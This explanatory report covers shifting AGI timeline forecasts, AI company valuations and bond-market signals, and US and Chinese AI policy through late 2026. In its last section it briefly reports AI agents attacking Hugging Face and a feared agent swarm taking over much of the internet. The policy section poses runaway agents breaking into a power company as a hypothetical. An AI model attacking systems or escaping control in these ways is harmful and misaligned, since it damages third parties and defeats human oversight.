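Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have shifted several times since 2024. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, in late 2024 and early 2025 OpenAI's first reasoning models made people expect AGI sooner, later in 2025 scepticism followed, and in early 2026 many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is typical of the middle period. Its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. When he didn't see it, he concluded that AI was unlikely to automate all of AI research before 2028 without a breakthrough.

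Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has documented its changes of mind better than most. The medians in the table refer to three milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Another is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would rather use alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

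| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028, previously 2027 | Not given separately | None |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | AI would speed up research less before it automated all coding |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons were growing faster, and Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive |
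| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' speed and on revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, previously 50% by the end of 2028 | 2027, previously about 2030 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The December revision came with a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. Kokotajlo also said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

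By April 2026 the team had reversed a good part of that delay. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He had also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. Both changes can bring the forecast forward considerably. In a rough calculation that starts from one hour, the figure Benjamin Todd gives for Opus 4.6, a horizon needs about 12.6 doublings to reach three working years of 2,000 hours each. That takes 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year saves another six months. The team's own model is more complicated and reaches earlier dates.

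The method that Lifland and colleagues preferred in August is less sensitive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Estimates based on METR's time horizons, programmers' speed and revenue gave similar dates, which reassured the team, but its members remained very uncertain. Lifland's dates ranged from June 2027 (a 10% chance) to October 2070 (a 90% chance).

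The November change was the biggest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They took METR's findings to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, a speedup *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of progress being that fast by November.

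This is hard to reconcile with a scenario that had been running 10% to 30% slow in August. However, the August figure averages many measures, while the November claim concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research and depends heavily on METR's guess about the cause. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, the low end of its range. If AI caused 80% of that, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

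### Learning or noise

Forecasters who are learning change their minds, but constant changes may mean they are reacting to nothing. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin have a way to tell the difference. For a yes-or-no question, they square each change in the forecaster's probability, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, and add up the squares. If she starts at probability p and uses evidence well, the total should average p(1 − p) over many questions. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25, or about six moves of 20 percentage points, so someone who regularly makes twenty such moves is overreacting.

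Outsiders could apply this test to the AI Futures Project, because it publishes whole probability distributions. They would need many questions with fixed wording, and the published medians are unsuitable because the milestone changed in November. Without such a test, people can easily read the same four revisions as honesty or as flailing, depending on which side they favor. The three revisions of 2026 look more like learning than the one in December 2025. New measurements prompted them, and they all went in the same direction, whereas the December delay came largely from rebuilding the model.

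November's change is the most doubtful, because so much of it rests on one report whose best evidence isn't public. Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he later became less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people are revising their dates too quickly. METR studied whether AI is automating AI research, not whether an AI that is superb at research would soon be superb at everything else, which is what people with later dates mostly doubt. They think progress in other fields depends on collecting data from those fields, and the report contains no evidence about that.

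Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the forecasters are correcting a mistake they should have noticed months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their own acceleration. Yet he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. He notes that small differences in how fast exponential growth accelerates can change the predicted dates dramatically, which is a good reason to prepare for several dates.

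Forecasters have also revised their timelines in opposite directions. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, while Kokotajlo's forecasts moved earlier overall. Either the Metaculus forecasters, Kokotajlo or both responded badly to the year's news, or they were forecasting very different things.

### Quoting forecasts selectively

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) reminding readers that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. A critic who calls the scenario a failed prediction if no intelligence explosion happens in 2027 is ignoring this. But its defenders could also claim success too easily, by pointing to the title if the explosion comes in 2027 and to the medians if it comes in 2030. The fair test is how much probability each author gave to the year in which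 it happens.

The Olympiad forecast has a similar problem. Even Williams cites the 2.3% and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as evidence that the forecasting record on capabilities favours people who expect superintelligence. He is right about capabilities, and results on the other benchmarks support him. But both examples became famous because of how they turned out, and people quote the price of hydrogen and the 17% grade for uplift much less often.

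Newspapers also tend to pick the most alarming forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with several, then says most people in AI safety still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### What the records can and can't settle

People who expected rapid progress have clearly done better on benchmarks. The superforecasters of 2022 underestimated progress on every AI benchmark in the table, the later panel has also underestimated it, and the enthusiasts in the 2025 survey were close. This is a reason to be suspicious of predictions that models won't pass some test within a few years.

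The record on economic effects is mixed. Revenue from AI has grown faster than most enthusiasts expected. Productivity, adoption by firms and public alarm have grown more slowly, as the normal-technology view would predict. Customers may be paying for benefits that don't yet appear in the statistics, or for benefits they only hope to get, and we can't tell which from the forecasts.

These track records don't show how much to trust a forecast of superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and views about long-run risks. A good forecaster of benchmarks knows how quickly scores rise, but superintelligence depends on steps that nobody has yet observed.

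One wrong assumption can also throw off a careful forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built a model of when AI would become transformative. Alexander's later review, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found her close on spending and the price of computing power. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, those rates give gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold, so her date was too late.

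The arrival of superintelligence, or its failure to arrive, would be weaker evidence about the forecasters than people might expect. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is exactly 50%, and a listener starts out trusting both men equally. The listener's odds would then move to 2.5 to 1 in favour of Kokotajlo's view if the explosion happens by then, and to 1.6 to 1 in favour of Erdil's if it doesn't. If companies or governments deliberately slow development, the outcome won't test forecasts that assumed no slowdown.

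Kokotajlo's and Erdil's smaller predictions may be more informative than their main ones. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

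## How expectations of AGI shape investment

Investors forecast AGI too, because the price of an AI company depends partly on what it could earn if AGI arrives. An investor can think AGI very unlikely and still pay a high price for the shares if the potential earnings are large enough. For example, a 5% chance of becoming a business worth $20 trillion adds $1 trillion to a company's expected value, before allowing for the wait. If investors want a return of 15% a year, that $1 trillion is worth about $250 billion today with an expected wait of ten years, or about $500 billion with a wait of five.

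The risk of extinction hardly affects the choice between AI shares and other investments, because no investment would benefit its owner if AI killed everyone. A more likely problem is that shareholders might not benefit from AGI even if humanity survives. OpenAI used to warn investors that it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI, and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

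### Paying for AGI or for revenue

Investors may simply be paying for growing sales. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of that revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, Anthropic would need about $625 billion to $815 billion in 2030.

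Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. To justify the company's price, revenue would have to grow by roughly 75% to 87% a year until 2030, which is extremely fast for a company that size. But it grew 45% in the third quarter, a pace that would more than quadruple it in a year. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company put its opportunity at about $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. Even $815 billion in revenue, roughly what the faster growth rate would produce by 2030, is only 2% of that, so the price doesn't require AGI.

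An AI company's price should follow its sales, profit margins and customer contracts if investors are paying for revenue, but should also move on news about capabilities, even when sales haven't changed, if they are paying for a chance of AGI. In October some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details (Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*). That favours the revenue explanation, although AI shares were falling generally at the time.

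Debt provides another clue, because lenders get back only their loan and interest, however much the company earns. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Very valuable shares and rather risky debt are consistent with a small chance of huge profits, but a five-year-old company with enormous bills might get the same rating anyway. Option prices would be a better test, because investors betting on AGI should pay unusually high prices for options that are worth something only if the shares rise several-fold.

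### Spending, revenue and debt

US rules require an independent audit of a company's full-year accounts before it first sells shares to the public, but not of its part-year figures. Reports about OpenAI, which is still private, mostly rely on unnamed sources. The capital spending figure comes from Tom's Hardware, which reported the Financial Times's total of spending plans after first-quarter results. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* gives the debt figure and relays The Information's report on OpenAI.

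| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic's operating loss, 2025 | $8.1 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company-stated |
| Anthropic's operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | $974 million | Company-stated |
| OpenAI's expected revenue, 2026 | $35 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Cash OpenAI may use up, 2026 | $45 billion | Unnamed sources |
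| Capital spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $725 billion, up from $410 billion | Company plans, press total |
| AI-related debt issued in 2026 | Over $500 billion | Press report |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of it came from notes that convert into shares. As optimism about Anthropic raised the company's value, the value of what it owed the noteholders rose too, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

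### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus, and the usual US legal protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover initial public offerings. The risk of being sued makes a prospectus better evidence of what a company believes than an interview is. But it also gives lawyers a reason to list every danger they can think of, so the warnings may partly reflect legal caution.

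In a 2 November amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic said it might imminently meet its threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company based this on internal estimates and expectations about future models, not current ones (Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026)). UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company admitted it had sometimes been slow to recognise an acceleration and might miss another. METR published its assessment three days after the amendment, well before the shares went on sale.

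Anthropic presents the same feedback loop as a reason to buy its shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* quotes the company as saying that the computing power it devotes to using Claude internally compounds its gains, "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Mowshowitz interprets closing the loop as Anthropic's core business plan, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet Anthropic also told investors that it doesn't expect Claude to be able to build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. The company can follow this plan and keep that oversight only as long as the oversight doesn't slow research much.

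Amodei's public essays put more emphasis on slowing down. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But the draft prospectus said that Anthropic needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to give in to business pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

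Anthropic has since postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, Világgazdaság reports. This is some evidence that Amodei meant it, but a short delay may suit shareholders. Only 27% of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, and much of the rest went to training and research.

Shareholders who object to a longer delay could do little to stop it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company that generally elects most of the board. The founders would lose money too, since their shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

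### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft gave the definition of AGI financial consequences. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had been achieved. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which would be hard to apply in a contract dispute. The $100 billion profit test that the companies reportedly agreed on in 2023 is at least easier to apply.

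Under terms OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI, but would stop receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue once the panel verified AGI. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Announcing an "AGI era" in September 2026 was much easier for OpenAI because no panel had to agree.

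### DeepSeek, GPT-5 and the flotation

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable reasoning model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's best public one. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million, a figure that excluded research and earlier experiments. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then.

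DeepSeek's R1 suggested that good models could be made cheaply, which was, if anything, a sign that AGI was closer. But Nvidia's share price fell because investors worried that AI companies would need fewer of its chips. Optimists replied that people would use more AI if it cost less, and by July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4 trillion. The fall suggests that Nvidia's share price depended more on who would profit from AI than on how soon AGI would come.

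GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, although models were still improving rapidly by METR's measurements. The same month, Altman said investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. By autumn, the talk of a bubble was mostly about financing. OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years and had annualised revenue of about $20 billion, and Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. The Bank of England warned in October that share prices could fall sharply. Nvidia nevertheless became the first company worth $5 trillion later that month, so investors evidently didn't treat one disappointing model as the end of the boom.

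Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold 980 million of them at $83 each, above its expected range of $70 to $78, raising a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, but closed just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). US share indexes hit seven-month lows that day.

Basu (2026), in *AI's great divergence*, described investors as betting on "nearly limitless technological progress". Anthropic's 17% gain on its first day of trading is weak evidence for that. The gain is close to the long-run average for newly listed American companies, and Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares, so a fairly small group of eager buyers could set the price. One analyst suggested in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) that some of them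 bought because they didn't want to miss out.

### Whether bond markets expect transformative AI

Share prices are an awkward guide to beliefs about AGI, because rapid growth raises future profits but may also raise the rate at which investors discount them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If people save less, borrowers have to pay more. A standard formula expresses this:

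r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth rate of consumption. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and nobody expects extinction, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues count as transformative, gives 31%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction would add ten percentage points.

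Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. They used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and surveys of expected inflation covering 89 countries. In the 2023 post that preceded the paper, they noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

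The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) tracks how US government bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

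Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with randomly chosen dates in the same years to see whether chance could explain the fall in yields. They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved earlier or later around them, and found that yields fell mainly around those where the forecasts moved earlier. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields, so the result held when they added more releases.

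The meaning of the fall is much less clear. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, with γ equal to 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. It would be odd if better AI generally made people expect slower consumption growth. The second explanation is ambiguous because the extreme outcome could be extinction or a world of unlimited abundance, and investors may have come to see either one as less likely.

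Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a different explanation from Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, investors differ in what they own, and AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If the gains go mostly to people who own AI companies, others may want safe bonds to protect themselves. Andrews and Farboodi mention further possibilities, including that AI could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

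If Maresca is right, low interest rates are poor evidence that investors expect no transformative AI. High rates would be ambiguous too. Bond yields rose in late 2026, as Chow and colleagues would predict if investors had begun to expect AGI, but heavy borrowing to build data centres could also have caused the rise. Andrews and Farboodi's result is decent evidence that model releases affect markets beyond technology shares. It doesn't show when AGI will arrive, or even whether investors think it would make most people richer.

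### A bubble in a useful technology

In a bubble, prices rise far above any reasonable estimate of future profits, often because buyers expect to resell at an even higher price. People who see a bubble in AI point to the debt. Világgazdaság reports that over three months the extra return lenders demand for risk rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. The Korea Times puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, more than the company's current annualized revenue. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, citing a Reuters count, reports that as of October Anthropic had to pay about 80% of its commitments whether or not it used the capacity.

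The same companies are often suppliers, investors and guarantors. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom were among the buyers when Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately alongside its flotation. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The leasing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Such arrangements can be sensible while customers keep buying, but if demand falls, a supplier could lose its sales, its investment and the money it guaranteed all at once.

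Anthropic's accounts are good evidence against the claim that the whole boom is empty. The company's computing costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). By June it still had $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. But real customers don't rule out a bubble, since investors can pay too much for a good business.

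British railways in the 1840s were useful, and their shares were overpriced. Share prices roughly doubled within a few years and then fell by about two thirds by 1850, but the country kept the railways. A crash in AI would probably leave less behind, because rails last for decades, while an AI chip may be out of date in a few years. The buildings and power connections would remain useful for longer than the chips.

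A crash could also delay AGI by cutting off the money for more computing power. Even if AGI arrives, its investors might not profit. If three companies built it in the same year and competed on price, most of the gains could go to their customers.

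## How the accounts have shaped policy

Even a government that doubts AGI is coming has to decide what to do about the companies trying to build it, and each account suggests an answer.

| Account | Policy it suggests | A supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | Stop | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| AGI is near and dangerous, but manageable with more time | Slow down and let outsiders check | Dario Amodei |
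| AGI is a contest with China | Build faster and remove rules that cause delay | The Trump administration |
| Talk of AGI hides present harms | Regulate the systems people already use | AI Now Institute |
| AI will spread slowly | Build resilience | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Present methods will not reach AGI | Leave research alone | Yann LeCun |

These pairings are looser than the table makes them look. Marcus agrees with LeCun about language models but wants much more regulation. Amodei wants to slow down and to keep advanced chips from China, so he belongs partly in the third row. People can also support a policy for reasons unrelated to AGI, so a law can fit an account without resulting from it.

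### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

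On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a second statement, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no particular policy, so Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei could all sign it. Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time because that year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world.

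British policy changed quickly that spring. A week after the pause letter, the government published a white paper in which it promised a "pro-innovation" approach and proposed no new regulator. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and on 7 June he announced a global summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration stating that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

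President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. It required companies to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Other parts dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, continuing work that the White House had published before ChatGPT came out. In this document, at least, officials' concerns about catastrophe did not displace concerns about present harms.

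The European Union addressed the two concerns in the opposite order. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 to regulate particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models whose training used more than 10^25 operations.

### The American reversal of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three weeks later his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

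Vance also told governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, because the rules may mainly protect it from competitors. He used this point to argue for less regulation, though critics of the industry also make it when they ask for more. He was also familiar with the superintelligence view. In May he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read AI 2027 and worried that if America paused, China might not.

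The White House called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". After GPT-5 disappointed people in August, two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, declared that predictions of imminent AGI had proved wrong. Sacks argued that the leading companies were close together and kept overtaking one another, whereas believers in a fast takeoff had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind.

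That was a fair description of 2025 and good evidence that no takeoff had begun. But it could not refute forecasts for 2027 or later, and METR's measurements at Anthropic have since made the announcement look premature. Sacks's reasoning also weakens the case for a race, because nobody gains a lasting advantage if the leading models stay level. He and Krishnan tended to measure winning by how much of the world uses American chips and models. That is ordinary commercial competition, and it would matter even if AGI were impossible.

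### What the race framing assumes

Someone who wants to win a race to AGI has to believe that the winner will gain a lasting advantage, that the rival is also racing, and that slowing down means losing. Trump expressed the first belief in November 2026, when he said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI stands for "super intelligence", now his administration's name for AI in general.

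In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most ambitious proposal based on this framing, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

The best argument for the first premise is that recursive self-improvement could let a country turn a lead of a few months into a lead of years, then use that lead to break through its rival's defences. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument five months before the commission reported, and he expected the government to take over AGI development.

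The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent. The United States had the only atomic bombs for just four years. The project's scientists started because they feared a German bomb, but they carried on after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. A superintelligence might give its owner a longer-lasting advantage than the bomb did. But companies can copy or steal AI models, and according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, the value of winning depends on what the winner could do in that time.

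Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AGI could provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent, because a country that thought it was about to lose the race would have good reason to sabotage the leader's project.

The third premise depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose two governments each value winning at 100, losing at 50 and a catastrophe at 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 5%, so each has an expected value of 0.95 × 75, or about 71. A government that rushes alone wins 90% of the time. The table gives a government's expected value for each combination of choices.

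| Combination | Catastrophe risk of 15% if one rushes, 20% if both do | Catastrophe risk of 40% if one rushes, 45% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 71 | 71 |
| It rushes and its rival is careful | 81 | 57 |
| It is careful and its rival rushes | 47 | 33 |
| Both rush | 60 | 41 |

At the lower risks, each government does better by rushing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. At the higher risks, each does best by copying the other. The numbers are invented, but they show why two people who agree about China can disagree about racing. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous should want a way to verify that the other side is being careful, because at high risk neither side gains by rushing if it knows the other is being careful.

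In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of having one and those of somebody winning it. They warned that such talk can persuade officials to neglect safety and avoid cooperation, even if nobody is racing yet.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence that China was rushing to build superintelligence, and that American companies and officials were using the idea to justify moving fast and resist regulation. If China's leaders concluded that America was racing for a decisive advantage, they might start racing as well. The concern that a government can't wait for proof of a rival's secret programme is a good reason to spend money on intelligence about China's plans, but a much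 weaker reason to remove safety rules at home before those plans are known.

### Whether China is racing

China's government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. Most of its published plans are about using AI in industry and public services. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, for example, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, this is a policy about diffusion.

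Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek says AGI is its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has talked about going beyond it to superintelligence. It is less clear whether the Chinese government wants to build AGI too. Nobody has published good evidence that it has a crash programme to do so, though a secret one might leave little evidence. American restrictions on chip exports would make such a programme harder to run.

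In public, Xi Jinping stresses cooperation. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in July he said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and that he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group. China is in second place and has something to gain from openness, so his speeches don't establish what he wants. Still, the available evidence fits a contest over markets, military uses and influence better than a state-led rush to build superintelligence.

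### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' accounts, which are similar except that China's foreign ministry wrote "AI" and the White House wrote "SI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

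A channel could be very useful if runaway American agents broke into a Chinese power company, because Beijing would need a way to learn that the attack was not deliberate. But the two sides also need to agree on what counts as an incident and who will answer the call. EconoTimes pointed out that, as of 17 November, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

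Two days later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision AI makes. This would broadly extend Biden and Xi's 2024 affirmation of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement on military decisions does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only Xi's more general wish that AI remain under human control.

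The United States and China could hold these talks and still be in a race. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. Bessent said that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition and that America "must stay ahead". His government tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

The talks are evidence against the strongest version of the framing, in which rivals can't cooperate on anything that matters. But neither government has offered to slow down, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

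### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Pressure to slow down returned inside the AI companies in 2026. Employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei linked to in his essay of 12 September. He wanted to slow down because AI had started to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

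Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, the only one Anthropic could take alone, it promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman replied that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that Musk called Amodei "right".

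Competitors who take the second step and agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, whatever their reasons. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies that want to make such an agreement, and suggests that Amodei's essay began a new phase in the debate.

The extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain would use up most or all of the American lead over China unless Chinese companies also slowed down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he proposes restricting chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from stealing models or copying them through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. This would help if Chinese progress depends heavily on American chips and models; otherwise, a slowdown of that length would need China's agreement.

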